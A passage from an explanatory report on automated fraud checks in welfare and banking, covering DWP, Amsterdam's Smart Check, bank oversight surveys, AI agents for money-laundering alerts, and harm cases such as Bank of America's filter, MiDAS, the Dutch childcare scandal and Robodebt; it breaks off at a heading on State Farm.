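In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that officials showed the IMA classified evidence that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. The model could still treat people differently by nationality, since other inputs can act as proxies, and DWP's own audit found that it flagged foreign nationals more than twice as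 often. The audit grouped all foreign nationals together, so it cannot show whether EU citizens in particular were affected.

The savings are small for a scheme of this size. Peter Schofield, then DWP's most senior official, told MPs that over three years staff had refused about 7,000 requests flagged by the model, saving less than £5 million (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). He also said that DWP has no programme of random checks to measure exactly how many requests are fraudulent. A small saving can still justify a one-day delay, but it weakens the case for a model that flags some groups much more often than others.

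DWP is now testing a different model, which picks existing Universal Credit claims for review. Only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, according to Administrative Fairness Lab researchers cited in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. These reviews are more intrusive than checks on advances, so a gap of the same size would do more harm.

Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* quotes the head of Universal Credit as saying that "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters". This is true in the sense that a model must flag some claims more often than others to be useful. But it justifies the model's bias only if the flags match actual fraud in each group, and DWP has not published evidence that they do.

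### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam set out to build a model, Smart Check, that met these objections. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias and do better than its own caseworkers. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports asked for the documents in January 2023 and, unusually, got them at once. Its analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, follows the model from its first version to its abandonment.

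Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model designed so that people can see how much each input contributes to a score. Its 15 inputs did not include gender or ethnic background. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city stressed that an employee checked the result. But the investigation is itself distressing, and an employee who then clears the applicant cannot undo that harm.

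The table below shows how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The row for applications that needed investigation is calculated from the error rates that Lighthouse Reports published.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Not Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed investigation | 470 | 597 | 1.27 |
| Flagged | 346 | 530 | 1.53 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 | 1.29 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |
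| Share of faultless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |

This model's flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants, which on an outcome test suggests bias against them. Yet a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong was 1.7 times as likely as a Dutch one to face an investigation. Both results are possible because the model flagged 59 per cent of the non-Dutch applications that needed investigation and only 44 per cent of the Dutch ones. Non-Dutch applications needed investigation 1.27 times as often, which explains only part of why they were flagged more.

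The city judged fairness by the third row, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is easier to calculate than the last row because it requires only the results of investigations and the size of each group, not knowledge of which unflagged applicants were faultless. But it shows a gap of 29 per cent between groups, while the gap in a faultless applicant's chance of being flagged is 70 per cent.

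These rates depend on labels from past investigations, and the city admitted that the labelling had been open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population. If caseworkers had been harsher on foreign applicants, some of the higher need for investigation that the table shows for this group is a result of caseworkers' prejudice.

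#### Four rounds of selection

The city tested the first version on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city compared the results with its caseworkers' selection, then reweighted the training data to correct the bias by nationality. In the summer of 2023, it used the reweighted model to screen every new application.

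| Who chose the cases | Who was more likely to be wrongly picked |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, and people with only Dutch nationality |
| First model | Non-Dutch people (by 30 per cent), and people with non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) |
| Reweighted model, on test data | Almost no gap between Western and non-Western nationalities |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Women (by 22 per cent), and people with Dutch nationality |

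The caseworkers were also biased, though in different directions from the first model. Overall, Lighthouse Reports judged the model more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers had been. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting the model widened that gap, although the city had not made the change with parents in mind.

The reversal in the live pilot is the most important finding, because the same model had passed its test on earlier applications. Lighthouse Reports does not identify the cause. The pilot lasted only three months, so chance may have contributed, and the applicants may have differed from earlier ones. The experiments with invented groups described above also suggest that reweighting is unreliable when groups differ in more than their rate of fraud. DWP's plan to fix its model by retraining could fail in the same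 way, even if the retrained model does well on last year's requests.

The model also failed to improve efficiency. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than those started by caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. The city could have raised it, but that might not have removed the new bias. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the project.

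The model screened all applications during the pilot, so the city could not compare it with caseworkers' selections from the same months. Leaving a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have let the city separate the model's effect from changes in who was applying. The city also measured needless investigations but not final rejections, so its figures do not show whether investigators' decisions narrowed or widened the gaps.

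Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, ask whether such programs can ever be fair. Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. This is a stronger claim than the impossibility theorem, since a model that separates good applications from bad ones more accurately can reduce bias by several definitions at once. Amsterdam did not find such a model, even though the one it tried was readable, the city government was willing and the work went on for years.

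### Rotterdam, France and Sweden

Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Without such tests, neither could have known whether its staff were correcting a disparity.

In 2023 Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an analysis of the Rotterdam model, which the city had trained on 12,707 past investigations using 315 inputs and had stopped using in 2021. The journalists changed a claimant's characteristics, recalculated the score, and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise it. This kind of test shows which characteristics affect the score, but not whether the people flagged committed more fraud, so it cannot establish how much of the difference in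 scores was justified. It also cannot show how investigators used the scores.

The Swedish evidence is closer to a full outcome test. In 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet examined a model that Sweden's social insurance agency used to select claims by parents who stay at home with a sick child. They used data from the government's social insurance inspectorate on just over 6,000 people investigated in 2017, some of whom the agency had picked at random. The random cases let them estimate how often the model flagged people who had done nothing wrong. It wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree more often than others. The agency would not explain how the model worked, arguing that doing so would help people cheat. As in Amsterdam, the main harm was the investigation, which had already happened by the time staff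 cleared anyone.

### Why banks publish so little

No comparable audit of a named bank's live fraud or money-laundering checks appears to be public. The company-run studies described earlier used simulated payments or artificial applications. In the Netherlands, customers with foreign-sounding names and Muslim organisations have complained that banks question their payments more often under money-laundering rules. Complaints can reveal a problem, but to calculate a rate, an auditor would need to know how many similar payments by other customers the bank let through, which only the bank knows.

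Banks often do not know their customers' ethnicity. US law generally stops lenders from asking, except for mortgages, where lenders must record it and report it with the decision. For decades, researchers have used the resulting public data to study refusals, but the data do not include fraud flags.

A bank can estimate ethnicity from names or postcodes, but errors in the estimates make any gap between groups look smaller. Suppose two groups are equally large, the bank wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest customers in one and 1 per cent in the other, and the estimate puts 80 per cent of people in the right group. The measured rates will be 1.8 per cent (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) and 1.2 per cent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2), a ratio of 1.5 instead of the true 2. A test that finds no difference using such estimates is therefore weaker evidence of fairness than it looks.

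Lack of data does not explain everything, because banks know their customers' ages. They could publish a table by age for their card checks, as DWP did for advances. In many cases they would also have better labels than DWP, since a cardholder can say whether she made a payment.

Money-laundering checks are harder to audit because a bank seldom learns whether its suspicion was right. The closest it usually has to a confirmed case is its own decision to report the customer. Suppose its model is twice as likely to flag customers who send money abroad, and analysts report one in ten of the flagged customers whether or not they send money abroad. The outcome test would show no bias. But if the analysts regard sending money abroad as suspicious in itself, they are applying the same assumption as the model, so their decisions are not an independent check on it. The bank would need the results of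 police investigations to tell whether the assumption is right.

Banks and public agencies also keep their fraud rules secret. Trendall reports that DWP withheld 17 fields of its transparency record, saying the details could help fraudsters. British government departments are at least instructed to publish such records, but only 11 of the 125 online in March 2026 mentioned fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026). A bank that publishes a gap between groups also gives claimants evidence against it, so it has little reason to publish one unless required to.

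Secrecy is a poor reason to withhold error rates, because a thief could learn almost nothing about avoiding the checks from a table of false positives by age. Amsterdam showed how outsiders can test a model without seeing personal records. Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and returned only totals for eight demographic groupings. Lighthouse Reports suggests this method as a template for public-sector algorithms, but a financial supervisor could also use it with banks. The method did not work perfectly, because the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. It also depends on trust, since the city could have sent false numbers. A supervisor with the power to inspect a bank's systems could check the totals against a sample of the records.

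## Surveys and interviews on how firms oversee their models

Banks publish almost no error rates, so outsiders know about their oversight mainly from what the banks tell regulators and researchers. Questionnaires and interviews can show who is supposed to decide, which controls exist on paper and where staff feel under pressure, but not how many wrong decisions a reviewer catches, because a firm that has never measured this cannot report it.

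### What British firms told their regulators

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervise British financial firms, have surveyed the industry's use of AI four times. The third survey, described in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), received 118 responses, 50 of them from UK banks. The fourth received 196 responses in 2026, but most of its detailed results come from the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Taking part was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) explains, so firms with weak controls could stay away.

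| Subject of the question | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | 75% of firms | 86% of firms |
| Systems mostly built or run by an outside supplier | 33% of systems | 39% of systems |
| Decisions without a person | 2% of systems are fully autonomous | 2% of firms have AI agents with broad autonomy |
| Understanding of the systems | 34% of firms "complete", 46% "partial" | 77% of firms rely on deep technical understanding for their own systems, 24% for bought ones |

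The 2026 figures come from Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps. The questions behind the last two rows differed between the two rounds, so those rows can't show a trend. Comparing the first two rows also needs care, because the mix of firms changed.

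In 2024, firms reported that 55 per cent of their AI systems made at least some decisions automatically. About a quarter of these were semi-autonomous, meaning they could decide a range of cases alone but were designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones.

The 2 per cent figure for fully autonomous systems may understate how many decisions are fully automated, because it is a share of systems, and a payment check makes far more decisions than most systems do. Suppose a bank has 50 AI systems. One is a fully automatic check on ten million payments a day, and the others make 1,000 decisions a day each. The bank would report that 2 per cent of its systems are fully autonomous, yet that one system makes 99.5 per cent of the decisions. The "semi-autonomous" category is also broad. It would include the online merchant's system described earlier, where ambiguous payments go to an analyst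 but about four in five payments never reach a person.

Percentages of systems also depend heavily on a few large firms. In 2026, ten respondents accounted for 43 per cent of all the systems reported and 62 per cent of those that firms rated most important. Percentages of firms have the opposite problem, because a small credit broker counts as much as a high-street bank.

### How well firms understand their models

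The 2024 question asked firms to describe their understanding of the AI technologies they used, whether developed in-house or bought. Each firm gave one answer for all its systems, and the typical large UK bank had 39. It is also unclear what "complete" understanding can mean, since nearly a third of the systems used gradient boosting, which builds models as hard to follow as the random forests described earlier. A firm that claims complete understanding probably means it knows the model's data, purpose and usual errors.

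The 2026 answers are more informative because they separate in-house systems from bought ones. Only 24 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding of bought systems, and most relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract. An analyst checking for fraud or money laundering may therefore be reviewing scores from a model that nobody at the bank can explain. In 2024, outside suppliers provided 64 per cent of the systems in risk and compliance, the part of a bank that usually handles such checks. In 2026, they provided 53 per cent of the systems that firms across the industry rated most important.

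In 2024, 81 per cent of firms using AI had some method of explaining their models, and 64 per cent used Shapley values. In the experiments with fraud analysts, explanations of this kind raised analysts' confidence without improving their decisions, so these figures show that firms take opacity seriously but not that their staff understand how the models work.

In 2024, 84 per cent of firms using AI had someone accountable for their overall AI framework, but most firms named three or more people or bodies as accountable for individual systems and their results. Banks and their suppliers also dispute who is responsible. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 institutions, suppliers and authorities in 151 jurisdictions for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), and its director, Bryan Zhang, concluded that accountability for AI failures is "unresolved" (quoted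 in Cambridge Network's *Cambridge report finds AI integration gap and risks in financial services*). The position is simpler for customers, because regulators hold the bank liable whatever its supplier did, as Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* points out.

### Which answers to believe

The British firms were answering their own regulators, who published only anonymous totals. They had reason to sound careful, so their admissions of weakness deserve more trust than their assurances. According to Lewis Silkin, firms in 2026 widely reported human approval, reviews before launch and checks on suppliers, but far fewer reported continuous monitoring or periodic review once a system was live. This is their most useful admission, because Amsterdam found new bias in its welfare model only through monitoring, after the model had passed its test.

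The FCA found the same weakness in its 2026 testing work with firms, and published examples that October. Some firms had added governance only after deployment, or had not adapted their monitoring when their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). One of the better firms kept a live list of signs that a customer was vulnerable, which its chatbot used to flag people who might need a human adviser. The FCA also criticised firms that gave customers technical explanations they could not understand or exaggerated how accurate their systems were, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026).

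Examples like these are better evidence that the problems exist than questionnaire answers are, because a regulator observed them. But the FCA did not say how many firms had each problem, and a firm willing to test its AI with its regulator is probably more careful than average.

### Who decides on a German loan

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) used interviews to study who decides on consumer loans of up to about €1 million in Germany. Most of the researchers work at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin. After a roundtable with 13 experts, they held 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten worked for lenders, in jobs from management to IT, and the others included debt advisers and staff of the credit bureau Schufa and the financial supervisor BaFin. The researchers adapted their questions to each person, but regularly asked people how they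 worked, how they understood the technology and what they thought automation was for.

The lenders' systems combine the bank's own data with a credit bureau's score and show the result as a traffic light. Green means that staff should generally approve the loan, and red that they should reject it. Yellow means that the result is inconclusive, so the case goes to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and decides largely independently. Like the online merchant, the lenders send a band of cases to human review, but their systems use rules set by management, not machine learning.

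An expert in credit risk management told the interviewers that the rating counts but people make the decisions. That is true of the unclear "yellow" cases. In clear cases, according to HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), front-desk staff have no authority to decide, though they can arrange special solutions for exceptional customers. The same bank could therefore truthfully tell a researcher that people make its lending decisions and tell a regulator that its system is semi-autonomous.

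#### Cases the yellow light misses

Some of the exceptions show why a review band is not enough. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The money would easily cover the gap, but the system classed him as having no income. Another interviewee recalled parents on parental leave who got a home loan only because a colleague agreed to process the application by hand.

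A system that lacks the decisive fact can give a wrong result with high confidence, so a case like the severance payment may be rated red and never reach a risk analyst. It gets a proper review only if someone at the front desk notices the problem. Online applicants often have no one to do this, and one banking expert complained that the forms have no free-text field for explanations. Applicants then have to make the judgements that bank staff used to make, without knowing which facts the system counts.

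Discretion can also hurt customers. A business adviser described credit staff turning down a sound customer because the bank had once lost money in the same industry. A financial researcher knew of a lender that would refuse a loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything on file looked good. We can't tell from these accounts whether the exceptions help more people than they harm, or which groups benefit.

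#### What discourages staff from overruling the system

Züger and colleagues identify several influences on whether staff depart from the recommendation:

- Pay and promotion. Staff rewarded for accurate forecasts may be more cautious than staff rewarded for the volume of loans they grant.
- Fear of blame. An employee who expects serious consequences for a single mistake may be less willing to go against the system. If she approves a loan against a red light and the borrower defaults, the loss is hers in a way that a default on a green light is not.
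- The bank's attitude to criticism. Staff may keep quiet about a fault in the system if managers dislike complaints about it.
- Professional self-image. Most interviewees thought human expertise superior, but some regarded the system as more objective than they were.

Many staff also misunderstood the system. Some who used it constantly called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. This matters in practice because an adviser who thinks the system has learned from thousands of past loans has more reason to defer to it than one who knows that somebody wrote a rule that doesn't account for severance pay.

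The study did not measure how often staff overruled the system or whether they were right to, so it cannot show which of these influences matter more. The interviewees spoke highly of experience, but they were chosen because they had a lot of it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals choosing between loan applicants without a model did no better than chance, although they had much less information than a real loan officer has. Züger and colleagues spoke to debt advisers but not to borrowers. They cite research in which people initially trusted a decision more when a human took part, which may explain why banks like to say that humans are involved in their decisions.

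### AI agents that investigate alerts

Staff roles are changing fastest in the investigation of fraud and money-laundering alerts. Normally an analyst gathers the customer's records, works out what happened, writes up the reasons, and closes the alert, escalates it or reports the customer to the authorities. AI agents can now do much of this.

In the 2026 survey, 80 per cent of the firms that answered the full questionnaire (about 84 firms) had deployed agents for some purpose. Most of these agents recommended actions that people then decided on and carried out. Fewer than 10 per cent of firms had or planned agents that would approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or start payments.

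Published accounts of individual banks vary in how much detail they give about human oversight. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its AI agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). Amalgamated Bank is still installing an agent from the banking software supplier FIS that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) reports that an analyst must confirm the closure of every case, and that each statement in the agent's account links to its source record.

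Starling Bank in Britain appears to have gone furthest in automating the handling of anti-money-laundering alerts. Its AI agent investigates an alert, documents the reasoning and issues a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026). Starling has not disclosed how much people review these decisions, how many alerts the agent handles or how many of the alerts are false.

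Starling's case shows that reviewing alerts is only part of oversight. In 2024 the FCA fined the bank the equivalent of about €34 million, partly because until early 2023 it had screened customers against only part of the UK sanctions list. It also had no formal method for testing its screening systems. A customer on the missing part of the list would have raised no alert, so only oversight of the screening system itself could have caught the error.

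#### Where the time savings would come from

The consultancy McKinsey says it has seen banks cut human processing time on transaction-monitoring investigations by more than 40 per cent (The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks' transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*). It also says AI agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when measured against a checklist. A complete report can still have the wrong conclusion. In the same article, a senior Commerzbank executive says "all judgments remain with our team".

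How much judgement analysts still exercise depends on which part of their work the agent replaces. FIS, quoting research by the company AnChain.AI, says analysts spend 40 to 60 per cent of their investigation time assembling data before analysing it. An agent that did all the assembling would save that much time. FNBO and McKinsey claim savings of about that size, so analysts could in principle spend as long on analysis as before.

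Amalgamated Bank projects much larger time savings, of more than 90 per cent on first reviews and about 98 per cent on deeper investigations. These forecasts are based on what the agent is supposed to do, not on measurements. Removing the data gathering could account for at most 60 percentage points of either saving. To meet the forecasts, the time left for analysis and writing up would also have to fall by at least three quarters on first reviews and by about 95 per cent on deeper investigations.

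Suppose a first review now takes 20 minutes, so an analyst handles 21 alerts in a seven-hour day. A 90 per cent saving would leave two minutes per review, and she would handle 210. FIS cites an estimate that 90 to 95 per cent of alerts in the industry are false, so about 10 to 21 of her 210 would be real. The links to source records would help her catch a false statement, but in two minutes she would have little time to spot a wrong conclusion drawn from correct facts, of the kind Sharma's language model drew.

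Some of the industry shares this concern. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*, reports that participants told the Bank of England in February 2026 that established controls were under strain as such systems moved into core processes. In *Agents of Change* (2026), the trade body techUK lists human oversight at scale among the problems firms are still working on. None of the claims that these agents save time includes a count of the alerts they wrongly closed or the customers they wrongly reported.

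## Cases in which automated fraud checks harmed people

Firms rarely count the honest people they refuse, but courts, regulators and official inquiries have sometimes counted them afterwards. Four cases are well documented: a bank's filter for disputed withdrawals in the United States, an unemployment-benefit system in Michigan, childcare benefits in the Netherlands and debt recovery in Australia. A fifth case, about insurance claims, is still only an allegation.

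### Bank of America's filter for disputed withdrawals

In 2020 Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 American states on prepaid debit cards. Its California cards had a magnetic stripe but no chip, although the bank had put chips in its ordinary debit cards since 2014. Thieves stole tens of millions of dollars from these accounts during the pandemic. A cardholder who reported a theft was entitled to an investigation. Until September 2020, staff investigating a report might compare the place of the withdrawal with where the cardholder lived, check the cash machine's camera footage, or phone the cardholder.

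Theft reports surged that summer. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank replaced these investigations with an automatic filter on 28 September 2020. If a report met any of the filter's three indicators, the bank decided that no theft had occurred. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025), the first indicator covered transactions made with a PIN. Every report of a stolen cash withdrawal met it, so the bank refused them all.

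The filter was a fixed rule that did not use a fraud score. It refused every report about cash withdrawals, true or false, so its recall and its false positive rate for those reports were both 100 per cent.

CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* says that a significant number of criminals had obtained benefits with false applications and then filed false theft reports to get more. The bank knew that the filter could not tell these criminals apart from victims. According to an internal presentation from September 2020, identifying fraud would take a detailed review of individual accounts, which was "unmanageable" given the volume.

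The CFPB counted about 188,000 reports, over some 180 working days, from people whom the filter had wrongly refused. If each report took an investigator an hour, about 150 full-time investigators could have handled them. If the bank had also received an equal number of false reports, it would have needed about 300. Hiring and training that many people in a pandemic would have been hard, but the bank had $2.5 trillion in assets.

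#### Frozen accounts

The bank also froze the accounts of most people whose reports the filter rejected. People could not use the benefits in a frozen account or receive new ones there. To unfreeze it, Californians generally had to prove their identity again to the state's benefit agency, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving only 1 per cent of the calls it received. The bank had not told the agency about the filter beforehand. People went weeks or months without their benefits, and some lost their homes or cars.

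The bank also applied the filter to old cases and reversed more than 11,000 refunds that it had granted to Californians after investigating their claims. Kuang Ting Chong, for example, had reported a $1,000 withdrawal in a city where he did not usually use his card. The bank investigated and told him in early September that his refund was permanent. A month later it took the money back, which left his account overdrawn, and his next benefit payments went towards the overdraft. The filter, a rule with no access to the evidence, overturned the decisions of people who had examined it, whereas in most proposals for human oversight a person checks a machine's decision.

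#### An appeal that few people could use

Staff no longer reviewed cases before the bank refused them, so they became involved only on appeal. The refusal letter gave no reason beyond suspected "fraud or suspicious activity" but said that customers could ask the bank to reopen the case. In the autumn of 2020, however, cardholders waited over an hour on average to reach the claims department. Azuri Moon, who had lost $1,800, says he spent about 11 hours on the phone over four days before he got through.

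Until March 2021, Californians could avoid going back to the state agency only if their complaint reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer or the media. Suing also seems to have prompted refunds. Lindsay McClure was 127 miles away when someone withdrew $1,003 from her account. The bank refused her claim a day after she made it, and its refund letter was dated the day after she sued. Candace Koole, who lost $8,760, got it back five days after lawyers filed a joint complaint. These accounts come from the claimants' sworn statements and have not been tested at trial.

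In March 2021 the bank began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts, and cardholders could prove their identity directly to the bank. The filter still made the decisions, but people had a realistic way to undo one of its effects.

#### Fines, refunds and a lawsuit that continues

The bank stopped using the filter in June 2021 because cardholders had obtained an injunction. In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2022), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. The bank accepted the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings. The CFPB found that over 100,000 cardholders had been affected, and its *Bank of America, N.A.* (2022) puts the harm in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The order required the bank to refund the stolen money, pay cardholders a lump sum for the time they couldn't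 access their accounts, and let them claim for larger losses. It also barred the bank from refusing cardholders' fraud reports or freezing their accounts solely because of an automated filter.

The OCC ended its order against Bank of America in June 2026, according to Reg Report's *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (2026) and Hill's *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (2026). That decision did not lift the CFPB's separate order.

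The cardholders' lawsuit is ongoing. In June 2025 the court let more than 100,000 Californians sue together, and that September an appeal court refused to hear the bank's challenge (Daily Journal, *9th Circuit denies Bank of America appeal in debit fraud class action*, 2025). The bank then argued that new evidence of benefit fraud made a joint trial impossible (Perera, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*, 2026). In August 2026 the judge largely rejected its attempt to win without a trial (Berg, *BofA Loses Bid To Exit COVID-Era Calif. Benefits Card MDL*, 2026). The cardholders' lawyers say a jury may now consider punitive damages, because the judge found it open to dispute whether the bank had acted with malice or oppression (Altshuler Berzon, *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion*, 2026). The ruling leaves that question for trial.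 A similar suit in Nevada, with 123 named claimants, is also proceeding (Bloomberg Law, *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program*, 2026).

### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began handling the state's unemployment claims in October 2013. It compared claimants' statements with employers' reports. According to claimants' later lawsuits, it sent people a questionnaire when the two did not match, often to an online account they stopped using once they found work. If they didn't answer in time, the system recorded fraud. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, so someone accused of taking $3,000 too much could owe $15,000 before interest. The state could also take the money from wages and tax refunds.

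The best-known figure about MiDAS, 93 per cent, is the share of reviewed fraud cases that the state found to be wrong. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the state had reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone, out of 53,633 that the system flagged between late 2013 and mid-2015. The system's precision on the reviewed cases was therefore 7 per cent. Michigan Advance gives 93 per cent as the system's error rate, but the false positive rate would be far lower, because most claims never raised an alert.

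A fuller review in 2017 separated the cases by who had decided them. The magazine IEEE Spectrum reported the results the following year.

| Who decided | Fraud findings | Wrong | Wrong findings (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The computer, with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

This is the only case described here that allows a comparison of decisions made with and without people. A fraud finding with some human involvement was about half as likely to be wrong. The staff may not have caused the difference, because the cases that reached them may have been clearer examples of fraud. "Some human involvement" could also have meant very little. Even if the staff did cause the difference, they still helped to wrongly accuse nearly 10,000 people.

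Lawyers who represented claimants, a federal lawsuit in 2015 and pressure from Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, exposed the errors. The state had little financial reason to look for them itself. Its fund of penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, though not all of that came from MiDAS. Legislators had just used $10 million of the fund to help balance the budget. By then, the state had repaid $5.4 million to people it had wrongly accused.

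Since August 2015, trained staff have decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information. The state agreed to wider reforms in 2017. After Michigan's highest court ruled that claimants could sue for damages, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022. Bridge Michigan describes the old system as designed to operate without human oversight, and reports that the state awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace it.

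### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and could demand it back. For years it applied the rules on an all-or-nothing basis, with the approval of the country's highest administrative court. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole €10,000. The court changed its interpretation only in October 2019.

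From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021.

A civil servant had to check each application that the model selected. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* says that the official received no information about why the score was high. If this is right, the official did not know what to look for and could either check everything, which took time, or treat the selection itself as a reason for doubt. By contrast, the British benefits department does not tell staff which requests for Universal Credit advances its model rated high-risk.

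It is hard to know how much of the harm the model caused, because some of the worst treatment began with investigators. In 2014 a team looking for fraud by childcare providers stopped the allowances of about 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. Many of these parents had a migrant background. An official committee later concluded that the tax office had shown institutional bias by treating such families as a group, without proof against each one. The model was used to choose whom to check, but people and the all-or-nothing rule turned the checks into debts of tens of thousands of euros.

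A lawyer for the Eindhoven parents, the national ombudsman, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws uncovered the scandal over several years. In 2017 a legal adviser at the tax office wrote that the office was in the wrong and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not act on her advice. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the treatment of the families an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned a month later, having promised each victim at least €30,000. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Before the payments came, some families had lost their homes and the authorities had taken more than 1,000 children of affected parents into care, though nobody has established how many of these cases the debts caused.

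### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's government began in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. It needed only arithmetic:

1. The computer compared a person's yearly income, as reported to the tax office, with the income she had declared every fortnight while she was on benefits.
2. If the two did not match, it asked her to explain the difference.
3. If she did not reply, or could not find her old payslips, it divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed that she had earned the same amount in every fortnight.
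4. It recalculated her benefit on that assumption and demanded the difference.

Step 3 is wrong for anyone whose income varied. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and then claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. The computer averages her A$13,000 over the whole year, which gives her an income of A$500 a fortnight while she was on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, she appears to have received A$175 too much each fortnight, or A$2,275 in total, although she owes nothing. According to the Michigan lawsuits, MiDAS used the same shortcut, spreading the wages that an employer reported for three months evenly over the weeks.

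Recipients often didn't know that their debt was based on an average, although the officials who designed the scheme did. The calculation was simple enough for a schoolchild to follow, so a more readable model would not have solved the problem.

Before the scheme, the department's staff checked about 20,000 mismatches a year, one at a time, often by asking the employer for payroll records. By late 2016 the scheme was sending out about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients now had to do the checking, for which they might need payslips from several years before, while staff answered the phone. Most of the savings came from this change.

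Appeals helped some individuals but did not correct the scheme. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, so the cases went no further. The tribunal's first-level decisions stayed unpublished, so people who never appealed learned nothing from them. The government conceded in a test case in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. As in the Netherlands, officials had received a warning years earlier, when government lawyers advised in 2014 that the method would probably be unlawful.

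The court that approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded that money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, less than A$300 a person. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

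### The allegation against State Farm

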